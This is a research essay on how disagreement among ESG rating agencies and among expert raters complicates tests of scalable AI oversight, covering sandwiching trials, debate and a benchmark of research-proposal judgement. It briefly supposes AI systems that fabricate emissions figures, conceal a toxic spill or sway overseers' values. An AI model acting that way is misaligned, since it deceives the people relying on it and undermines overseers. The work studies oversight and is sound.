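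The average rating predicted news less well for companies on which the raters disagreed. We would expect this either if disagreement were a sign of noise or if the raters cared about different things and the news covered only some of them. The algorithm's scores also depend on judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as good ESG news. Serafeim and Yoon call predicting news a core attribute of a good rating but only one dimension of its quality.

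Newer evidence suggests that a company can have both a good rating and a bad violation record. In an undergraduate thesis, *Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other?*, Rosado Monge (2026) found that environmental scores and regulatory violations both help to predict environmental incidents in the news. Companies with high ratings and many violations were more likely to have bad news later, a warning that an investor who looked only at the ratings would miss.

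Each outcome checks only some of what people mean by ESG performance.

| Outcome | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share returns | What investors come to value | Harm that never affects the share price |
| Emissions, fines and spills | Environmental harm from sites in the United States | Foreign sites, suppliers, treatment of workers, greener products |
| ESG news | Events that reporters notice | Problems that stay hidden or attract little interest |

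These tests are good evidence that ratings aren't pure noise, but weaker evidence that an average reveals a company's overall performance. If one pooled rating predicted fines best and another predicted labour disputes best, we would have to decide how much each outcome matters to say which was the better ESG rating, and we couldn't work that out from the outcomes themselves.

### When raters have different preferences

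Averaging makes sense as a way to find the truth when the raters are estimating the same quantity. Weights may not be estimates at all. If one investor cares mostly about the climate and another mostly about workers, an average of their weights is a compromise, but neither investor was trying to guess it. Berg, Jay and colleagues use a voting paradox from the eighteenth century to show how hard such preferences are to combine. Their example is about fruit, but it works equally well with companies. Suppose everyone agrees on these scores:

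| Company | Climate | Labour | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One investor cares only about climate and ranks the companies X, Y, Z. Another cares only about labour and ranks them Y, Z, X. A third cares only about governance and ranks them Z, X, Y. If they vote on two companies at a time, X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z by two to one, and Z beats X by two to one. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking, although each investor does. The data contain no errors, so better measurement wouldn't help. Averaging the ranks gives all three companies a 2, and no investor thinks they are tied.

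In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a general result about such cases. Suppose at least two voters, but not infinitely many, each rank three or more options. Arrow proved that no rule for turning their rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
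- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on any other option.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preference for one option over another always prevails.

Berg, Jay and colleagues write that, by Arrow's theorem, a function capturing society's preferences can't be guaranteed to exist unless it coincides with one person's preferences. The theorem is narrower than that. It allows a collective ranking in many particular cases, such as when the voters agree, and it allows rules that give up one of its conditions. It also applies to rankings, whereas ESG ratings are numbers that show how far apart two companies are. An average can use that extra information, so the theorem doesn't rule out averaging.

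But averaging requires one agency's points to be comparable with another's. Suppose agency A scores company X 10 points above Y, while agency B scores Y 12 points above X. If both agencies' scores have a standard deviation of 10, dividing by it gives X a lead of 1.0 at A and Y a lead of 1.2 at B, so Y has the higher average. If A then rates more companies and the standard deviation of its scores falls to 5, X's lead at A grows to 2.0 and X has the higher average, even though neither agency has changed its score for either company. Putting ratings on a common scale in this way therefore violates Arrow's third condition.

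Berg, Koelbel and colleagues have to define the truth that the ratings approximate. For a single indicator such as carbon emissions, it is the amount the company actually emitted. For an overall rating, it is the score a company would get with error-free indicators and the weights of a "representative ESG investor". If investors' preferences conflict as much as those in the table, it isn't clear who that investor is. The correction can still estimate something the ratings have in common, but whether that is the company's true performance depends on whose weights we accept.

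Even when rating agencies agree on how much weight to give an issue, their agreement may not show how important it is. Berg, Jay and colleagues ask what an agency should do about child labour in an industry where it doesn't affect companies' finances. The agency could decline to measure it, or measure it and leave it out of the overall score. An agency that serves only investors who want higher returns might reasonably give it no weight. If six agencies all did so, their average would give it no weight either, but their agreement wouldn't show that child labour is unimportant.

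### How much of the disagreement is about values?

Supporters of pooling can reply that weights matter little in practice. Berg and colleagues attribute only 6% of the disagreement between agencies to differences in weights. Even if all of those differences reflect preferences, the remaining 94% of the disagreement has other sources, and averaging might still remove much of it.

The 94% of the disagreement attributed to scope and measurement also contains value judgements. An agency's view of what matters affects which topics it leaves out (scope) and which indicators it picks for a topic (measurement). Berg and colleagues count MSCI's scores for how much an issue matters as scope, but describe them as essentially setting company-specific weights. An agency chooses indicators for labour practices partly for practical reasons, since one figure may be easier to obtain or verify, and partly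 based on what it thinks a company owes its workers. The decomposition doesn't separate practical choices from value judgements, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is about values, but the 6% attributed to weights is probably far too low.

The 6% also measures only differences between the agencies. It would be zero if they all used the same weights, even if a critic would dispute those weights, as in the child labour example.

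Pooling doesn't avoid these choices. If three of six agencies give lobbying a weight of 0.1 and the others ignore it, the average rating gives it a weight of 0.05. No agency chose that figure, and it could change if a seventh agency joined the pool. An experimenter who uses the average as an answer key adopts these weights without having to defend them.

Pooling is most useful for questions whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's weights. For one company in five, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv appear to disagree on whether the chairperson and chief executive are different people. If the two agencies are equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, each is right about 89% of the time. Adding a third agency of the same quality and taking a majority vote would raise this to about 96%. But an experimenter could also look up the answer in the company's annual report. It is much harder to look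 up whether the company treats its workers well, and a majority vote on that question may only show which idea of good treatment is most common among the agencies.

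## Testing oversight when expert labels conflict

A test of AI oversight has to score people's answers against an answer key. For a question such as how well a company treats its workers, ESG agencies supply several keys that contradict each other. Sandwiching experiments so far have used questions with a single accepted answer, so their results don't show what would happen with an ESG rating.

### How sandwiching works

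Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to use existing models to practise for a problem that more capable models will pose. Non-experts work with a model that has most of the knowledge needed for a task but doesn't reliably use it well, and experts check the results only at the end. For example, people who barely know French could use a model to translate letters into French, and fluent speakers would then mark the translations.

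Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts train or question the model and revise their approach until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts then compare its performance with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether such methods work, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do. A successful method should work on the first attempt.

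Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the study used fixed answer keys instead of experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, while the model had the full text.

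The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 alone. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored so high alone (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as a non-expert.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
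| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, combined by a weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The expert figure for the exam questions is an earlier guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the one for the stories comes from readers with no time limit. We can summarise results like these by the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the method closes:

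share recovered = (assisted − unaided) ÷ (expert − unaided)

For the exam questions, this is (75.4 − 57.2) ÷ (90.0 − 57.2), or 55%, and for the stories it is 63%. Researchers who supervise strong models with weak ones use a similar metric called performance gap recovered.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. Participants found the model more helpful on factual questions than on interpretive ones, where it seemed to make more things up. Bowman and colleagues list their use of unambiguous multiple-choice questions as one limitation of their results.

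Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. This may only mean that people chat for longer about harder questions. But it also suggests that some of the gain could come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy would stop helping once models know everything their overseers know.

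### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Oversight methods will matter most for tasks without an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They worry that this research could contain unnoticed errors, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, but judging how much we can infer from the result about an AI system's real-world behaviour is fuzzy.

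Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it show one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. They had decades to correct that mistake, but someone who wrongly judges a dangerous AI system to be safe may not get the chance to correct theirs.

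To test oversight on hard tasks, researchers need substitute tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds. One is research completed after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have read the result. The other follows the sandwiching design and uses tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for laypeople.

An ESG rating could be mistaken for a task of the second kind. The task is fairly crisp within an agency, because analysts share a written method, but fuzzy across agencies. A researcher who recruited experts from only one agency would see them agree with each other and find the task easy, and would have no reason to suspect that experts at other agencies would disagree.

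### What a sandwiching result assumes

To conclude from a sandwiching test that an oversight method works, we have to assume that:

1. the experts are more accurate than non-experts who use the method;
2. the experts' errors are unrelated to the method;
3. a different choice of experts would lead to the same verdict;
4. matching the experts is the right goal.

ESG agencies are sometimes less accurate than a layperson with a capable model would be. For example, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv may each be wrong about one company in nine when they record whether the chairperson and chief executive are different people. Participants who had a model find the relevant page of the annual report could be right almost every time. If the answer key came from either agency, their correct answers would count as errors for the companies that agency got wrong. Participants might also forecast pollution better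 than the raters. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's environmental ratings added almost nothing to a forecast based on a company's past emissions, size and industry, all of which a model could look up.

Experts in other fields can also disagree with the answer key. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 difficult medical exam questions. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, yet individual clinicians matched the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither clinician gave the official answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American medical practice differed.

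The way they chose the questions may have made this worse. According to the answer key, GPT-4 had got 80% of them wrong. When the key is wrong and the model is right, the model appears to fail, so selecting the model's apparent failures also selects mistakes in the key. Sandwiching carries the same risk because it needs tasks on which the model does worse than the experts. A researcher who picked hard cases from companies that a model and MSCI rate differently would collect MSCI's errors along with the model's.

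An expert who sees the model's answer in a sandwiching test may approve or reject it partly because it came from a model. The clinicians could see GPT-4's answer when they gave their own, because the researchers needed comments on the model's reasoning. After the first 149 questions, the researchers told them that the model was right on only 20% of the set. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model 69% of the time before this and 58% afterwards, while the others' rates of agreement hardly changed.

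ESG agencies rate companies before any trial begins, which removes that problem. But agencies and language models both read companies' reports. If a company exaggerates in its report how well it manages water, the agency and the assisted participants may both give it a high score, and the shared mistake would count in favour of the oversight method. The model may also have read news stories that mention agencies' ratings, which would unintentionally break the ban on using the experts' work.

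### Why the best judge may not get the best score

A third problem arises even if the agencies' errors are unrelated to the method and to each other. Each agency's ratings reflect its own quirks as well as the trait that the agencies share. With a reliability of 0.54, a single agency's ratings would therefore correlate at only √0.54, or 0.73, with those of a perfect judge of that trait. A worse judge can achieve a higher correlation by copying some of the agency's quirks.

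To see how much higher, let the trait account for 0.54 of the variance in agency A's ratings and A's quirks for the other 0.46. A system that judges the trait perfectly and adds half of each quirk has a correlation with A of

(0.54 + 0.5 × 0.46) ÷ √(0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46) = 0.77 ÷ 0.81 = 0.95

| System | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with the shared trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the trait perfectly | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
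| Also adds half of A's quirks | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Copies A completely | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

A developer who used only A's ratings would rank these systems in exactly the wrong order. Checking the systems against B's ratings as well would reveal the problem, provided B doesn't share A's quirks.

Some quirks would be easy to copy. MSCI gives mining companies much lower ratings on average than S&P Global does, so a system could match MSCI better by marking down every mining company, without learning anything about any of them. Several agencies may share other quirks. Kim and colleagues note that MSCI and S&P developed an industry classification together, while Refinitiv and Sustainalytics each use their own. A system that had learned to compare companies within the shared classification might agree with both MSCI and S&P Global, and a researcher could mistake this for confirmation from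 two independent experts.

Less reliable labels lower the ceiling on how well a judge can correlate with them. *ESG ratings* (2022) examined four agencies' ratings of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and put their reliability at 18.3%. If that figure applies to one agency's ratings, even a judge that perfectly measured what the agencies' ratings have in common would correlate with any one agency's at only about 0.43.

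### One trial, two verdicts

In a hypothetical sandwiching trial, two ESG raters, A and B, serve as the experts. Without help, the non-experts' ratings correlate at 0.30 with each rater's. With help from a model, they correlate at 0.60 with A's and 0.32 with B's. A's and B's ratings correlate at 0.54 with each other, which we can take as expert performance.

| Answer key | Unaided | Assisted | Expert | Share of the gap recovered |
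|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 ÷ 0.24 = 125% |
| Rater B | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.02 ÷ 0.24 = 8% |

Laypeople using the method do better than experts when scored against A's ratings, but the method hardly works when scored against B's. Reporting the average, 67%, would make the method look fairly good, although neither rater's scores support that conclusion.

A share above 100% is possible and doesn't necessarily indicate an error. Two raters with their own quirks will correlate less with each other than either does with a perfect judge, so non-experts who judged the shared trait very well could also exceed a correlation of 0.54, but they would do so with both raters. In this trial, the assistance must have brought the participants closer to something in A's ratings that is missing from B's.

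We can estimate how much of the improvement reflects the shared trait if we assume that A and B are equally reliable and that the participants picked up none of B's quirks. Dividing the correlation between the participants' ratings and B by 0.73 then gives the ratings' correlation with the trait, which rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. Under the same assumptions, the assisted ratings correlate at about 0.41 with A's quirks, almost as strongly as with the trait.

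We still wouldn't know whether the method failed. A's quirks might be errors, such as outdated lists of chairpersons, or they might be real information about a topic that B ignores. If A covers lobbying and the model helped participants find lobbying records, they have learned something true. The experimenter would have to look at which topics changed the participants' ratings.

Chance could also affect the results of a small trial. With 100 companies, a correlation of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.09. A change of that size would move the share recovered by 37 percentage points, so the 8% figure is very uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.60 and 0.32, which is more than three times its own standard error.

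Li and Yu's study of financial analysts is a milder, real example of results that depend on the rater. They compared the companies that analysts recommended buying before and after the analysts first used language models in their research reports. The companies' average MSCI score rose from 4.17 to 4.52, a change very unlikely to be due to chance. Their average score from LSEG, formerly Refinitiv, rose from 0.526 to 0.550, which is only weak evidence of any change. The two agencies' scores cover different numbers of recommendations, so this doesn't prove that the agencies disagree about the effect. But a researcher with only MSCI's scores would draw a much firmer conclusion than one with only LSEG's.

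### How scope, measurement and weight distort the test

Scope divergence can lower participants' scores even when they have learned more. Suppose rater A covers water, labour and lobbying, rater B covers only water and labour, and each rater weights its topics equally. Scores on the three topics have equal variance and are uncorrelated. If participants know everything about water and labour and ignore lobbying, their ratings correlate at 1.00 with B's and 0.82 with A's. If a model then teaches them everything about lobbying and they include it in their ratings, the correlations become 0.82 with B's and 1.00 with A's. Telling participants in advance which topics count would prevent this.

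Weight divergence contributes little to the agencies' disagreement, but it could matter much more in a trial on companies with mixed records, which an experimenter might choose as the most interesting cases. If everyone scores a company +1 for climate and −1 for labour, its rating is +0.4 with weights of 0.7 for climate and 0.3 for labour, but −0.4 with the weights reversed. Participants could learn both scores perfectly and still get the sign of the rating wrong by using different weights.

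Measurement divergence is harder to remove with instructions, because raters who agree on a topic can still score different things. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) explains that MSCI reports how far a company manages its exposure to ESG risks, while Sustainalytics reports the risk that remains unmanaged. An oil company with an excellent safety programme might manage a lot of risk and still leave a lot unmanaged. If a participant discovers the programme and raises the company's score, the new score may be closer to MSCI's and further from Sustainalytics's.

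Measurement divergence also includes mistakes. If a rater has the wrong figure for a company's emissions, participants lose marks for finding the right one, and an oversight method that helps people check facts will look worse than one that helps them guess what the rater thinks. An experimenter could correct such errors by checking the rater's data. The oil company example involves no error, so the experimenter would instead have to say which kind of risk participants should rate.

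### Is matching the experts the right goal?

If a question has a factual answer that the experts know, non-experts should end up agreeing with them. This is less clear when the disagreement is about values. Suppose a participant believes that using child labour should lower any company's rating, but the agency that supplies the answer key serves investors who care only about returns and gives child labour no weight. If a model persuaded the participant to ignore child labour too, the test would record an improvement, even though the participant had learned no fact that counts against their original view. The test could therefore favour methods that talk people out of their values over methods that respect them.

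A defender of sandwiching can reply that contested values are a small part of what overseers have to judge. An AI system that invents a company's emissions figures or conceals a toxic spill has done something wrong whichever agency's priorities we share, and a method that reliably exposes such failures would still be useful. That is a good reason to keep testing oversight methods on these cases, but an overall ESG rating is a poor way to do it. The rating mixes such failures with differences in priorities, and an experimenter who has only the overall rating can't separate them.

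### Does splitting the judgement help?

Many oversight methods break a hard judgement into smaller ones. An overseer who can't judge a company's whole environmental record might be able to judge its water use, energy use and waste separately. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can give a clear, correct answer to each part. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about some parts, but think that splitting the judgement still helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole.

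ESG raters agree less on individual topics than on overall scores. Water scores from different agencies correlate at 0.36 on average, so a judge that perfectly measured what those scores have in common would correlate at only 0.60 with a single agency's water score, compared with 0.73 for overall ratings. A test that graded each topic against one agency's scores would therefore have a worse answer key than a test that graded only the overall rating.

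Recchia and colleagues found something similar outside finance when they built *FindTheFlaws*. Two medical experts reviewed 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgery and noted any that were false, misleading or illogical. They split on 479 sentences, which was a fifth of the total and 44% of the 1,077 that at least one of them criticised. Yet the main reviewer consistently judged the official answer to each question the better of the two options. Some of the contrast probably arises because agreeing on a choice between two answers is easier than agreeing on every fault in an argument. Still, the experts' acceptance of an answer was a poor guide to whether they would accept each step towards it.

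Splitting a rating into parts can still help when raters disagree about the parts, because agreement is not the same as accuracy. Raters may agree on an overall score because their differences happen to cancel, and separate topic scores would reveal those differences. Splitting works best when it continues until each part is a question of fact. If asked "How well does this company manage water?", one rater might judge pollution and another consumption. "How many litres did it draw from rivers last year?" avoids that ambiguity, and an overseer could check the answer. Someone still has to decide how to combine the answers, but they would have to state that decision openly, so others could dispute it.

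Combining the parts is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues warn that oversight methods don't yet deal well with parts whose errors are related. Suppose ten topic scores each have an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated, their average has an error variance of 0.1. If each pair of errors correlates at 0.3, the variance is 0.37, almost four times as large. If all ten scores come from the same sustainability report, they provide much less evidence about the company than ten independent scores would.

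### Debate and its rivals

Another approach is to have AI systems debate the answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 show when this helps, but all of them used questions with known answers.

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* tested whether people can catch a model's mistakes when they know it is usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model's first answer was correct for three of the four questions. After chatting with the model, participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its first answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. Reading these arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not clearly improve their accuracy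 overall.

In the second study, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The half who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who worked without any AI help also reached 73%. Doing the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

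Confirmation bias would be harder to detect with ESG ratings. A participant who has seen a model's favourable rating and then reads the company's own sustainability report will find plenty to support it. The participant's growing confidence looks like successful oversight if the answer key comes from an agency that also rates the company highly, but like bias if it comes from a less favourable agency. An experimenter could learn more by randomly varying the model rating that participants see first. If participants who see higher ratings also give higher final ratings, the model's suggestion is influencing them, whichever agency is right about the company.

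In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

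A developer needs an answer key to check in advance whether the critic is better than the judge. For ESG ratings, a critic that resembles MSCI could look better than the judge when checked against MSCI's ratings but worse when checked against Sustainalytics' ratings. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings carry over to fuzzier tasks, but say this needs more work.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried having models work together instead of using debate, which normally ends with the judge choosing a side. Two strong models start with different answers. In each of up to five rounds, they read each other's arguments, look for the crux (the premise or step that causes the disagreement), and either keep their answer or adopt the other one. A weaker model then gives the final answer.

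The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which the two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, without discussion | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which model was better could have ignored the discussion and used that model's answer. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. Most of the judge's wrong answers must therefore have come from cases where both models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps.

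An answer key made those traps visible. Two models that discussed a company's water management would probably also come to agree, but nobody could tell from that whether they had found an error in the data or merely adopted the same view of what matters. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that when disagreements arise naturally, it is harder to guarantee that each has a well-defined correct answer.

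The search for a crux could still be useful on contested questions if the models didn't have to agree on a final answer. They might report that they accept the same figures, but that one scores the company high because it pollutes little and the other scores it low because it uses a lot of water in a dry region. The overseer could then decide which matters more. But a test that gives credit only for matching a single rater would penalise the models for leaving the disagreement unresolved.

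### Language models scored against ESG agencies

Several studies have compared language models with ESG agencies, but not to test oversight. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistants’ Evaluation of Environmental, Social, and Governance*, Chan (2024) asked Microsoft Copilot to score companies' ESG performance and compared its scores with professional ratings to see whether it could replace them. A close match would show that Copilot can imitate those raters. Showing that it could replace them for every purpose would also require evidence that the raters measure the right thing.

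A poor match can be equally hard to interpret. *Exploring the predictive capacity of ESG sentiment on official ratings* used a language-model method that needs only a few examples to measure how positively companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies, write about ESG. The results had no discernible relationship with ratings from Refinitiv, S&P and Bloomberg. The method may have measured the reports' sentiment wrongly, or the companies may view themselves differently than the agencies do. The paper presents the tool as a way to measure the companies' own views, which don't have to agree with the agencies' ratings.

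Cai and colleagues use a benchmark to test an agency's rating instead of assuming the rating is correct. In their example, MSCI rated the electronics manufacturer Luxshare BB. They estimate that ambiguous definitions in what companies disclose could justify an upward adjustment of 1.2, though that adjustment depends on their own criteria.

None of these studies compares non-experts who have a model's help with non-experts who don't. There appears to be no published sandwiching trial on ESG ratings, although the materials for one exist. An experimenter could save dated copies of several agencies' ratings, then randomly assign participants to rate companies with or without a model's help. Scoring the same answers against each agency's ratings separately would take almost no extra work and would show whether the conclusion about the oversight method depends on the choice of agency.

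## Expert disagreement in tests of AI judgement

ESG agencies choose their own methods and compete for customers, so their disagreements might be a poor guide to disagreement among experts whom an AI developer recruits and instructs. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide unusually detailed evidence about such experts in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals, a typical fuzzy task, and then tested whether AI models could predict the researchers' preferences. If AI agents are to do much of the research on AI safety, developers need to know whether those agents can tell a promising proposal from a weak one.

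### How the researchers judged the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 human-written proposals for a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. For each proposal, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. One asks what research would help when a model's defences score well in tests but fail against new kinds of attack. Opus 4.6 then drafted many proposals for each question, and a selection process kept three per question, 135 in total.

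The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, in three stages:

1. Each researcher worked alone. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their judgement.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
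3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence.

Unlike the ESG agencies, the researchers all followed the same written instructions. For example, they had to judge an idea on its merits instead of on how well it answered the question, and mark it down if it repeated a well-known paper. They had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it.

Two people who have just discussed a proposal tend to agree about it, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

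### How often they agreed

If the researchers had chosen at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Only the strongly confident judgements made after discussion were clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues describe this as a rise from 53% to 68%. Dropping the less confident judgements accounts for the first 6 points, and discussion accounts for the other 9. Discussion didn't increase agreement across all judgements.

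Even the 9 points could be partly luck. They come from comparing 70 judgements with 58, of which one researcher supplied 30. The standard error of the difference is about 8 points if we treat the judgements as independent.

There is some evidence that discussion does more than cancel out noise. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's original scores with their partner's, agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging. In a discussion, a partner can point out a sentence that the other person has misread, while averaging leaves part of the resulting error in the score.

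An agreement rate near 50% doesn't mean that the researchers were guessing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to researchers who are right 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% to researchers who are right 80% of the time. If the researchers share some mistakes, they are less accurate than these figures. If neither proposal is really better, the calculation does not apply.

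### Where the 77% comes from

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For proposals that answered the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. They therefore also paired proposals that answered different questions, which was possible because the researchers had scored everything on one scale.

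This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

The correct answer for each pair, called the gold label, is one researcher's preference, not a consensus or a majority vote. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. A model that shared those two researchers' preferences could therefore score well even if the other eight disagreed with it.

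Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the gold labels 77% of the time. Agreement was hard to measure for proposals that answered different questions, because often no one in the opposing discussion pairs had scored both. In those cases, they compared one researcher's score for one proposal with another researcher's score for the other. Suppose the gold label favours proposal X over proposal Y, two other researchers gave X scores of 4 and 2, and two more gave Y scores of 3 and 1. X scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons.

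| Score for X | Score for Y | Agrees with the gold label? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |

Agreement for this pair would be 75%. The method ignores ties, which left 85 of the 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues think this slightly underestimates agreement, because a strict researcher's score for one proposal may be compared with a lenient researcher's score for the other. In a summary of the work, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. But agreement was only about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most common proposals. Baig and colleagues also justified their filters partly by showing that the filters raised agreement among the same ten people, so a new group of researchers might agree with the labels less often.

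### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5, another Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The researchers don't discuss ESG ratings, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Main cause | Share | Closest ESG equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings | 23% | Measurement |
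| Different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty count | 21% | Weight |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Measurement |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Measurement |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Measurement |
| Unclear how far a proposal answered the question | 5% | Scope |
| Other | 19% | None |

On this reading, measurement accounts for 55% of the disagreements, almost the same as its 56% share among ESG agencies. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the TASTE figure is a share of conversations, while the ESG figure is a share of the variation in the gap between two ratings. Some disagreements also fit two headings. For example, researchers who differ over a proposal's importance may care about importance to different degrees, which is a difference in weight, or may expect the proposal to achieve different things,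 which is a difference in measurement.

Scope accounts for 38% of the disagreement between ESG agencies but very little of the disagreement between the researchers, probably because the researchers had common instructions about what to judge. Weight accounts for a larger share than it does among the agencies. This may be because the instructions listed several qualities of a good proposal but didn't specify how much novelty could make up for a lack of importance.

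In one case, two researchers discussed proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The first preferred a simple study of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in the model, because it seemed the natural first step. The second thought this study lacked novelty and preferred a proposal that built on a finding that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

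More time would probably have resolved many of the misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which together make up about a quarter of the disagreements. An experiment could settle different expectations about a technique, which are harder to resolve by reading, but not disagreements about how much novelty should count.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. The average was 52%. Newer models didn't consistently do better. Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%.

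The 60% score is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more computing power to reason with, which suggests some ability, though both scores come from the same small set of labels.

Some of the models' errors resemble scope divergence. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models often focused on this anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 31% of those pairs, compared with 69% of the pairs from different questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs.

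Other errors look more like weight divergence. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' novelty judgements correlated with the gold labels at 0.36 to 0.51 but had little connection with which proposals the models chose. Their importance judgements correlated strongly with those choices, at 0.56 to 0.83, but at no more than 0.23 with the gold labels.

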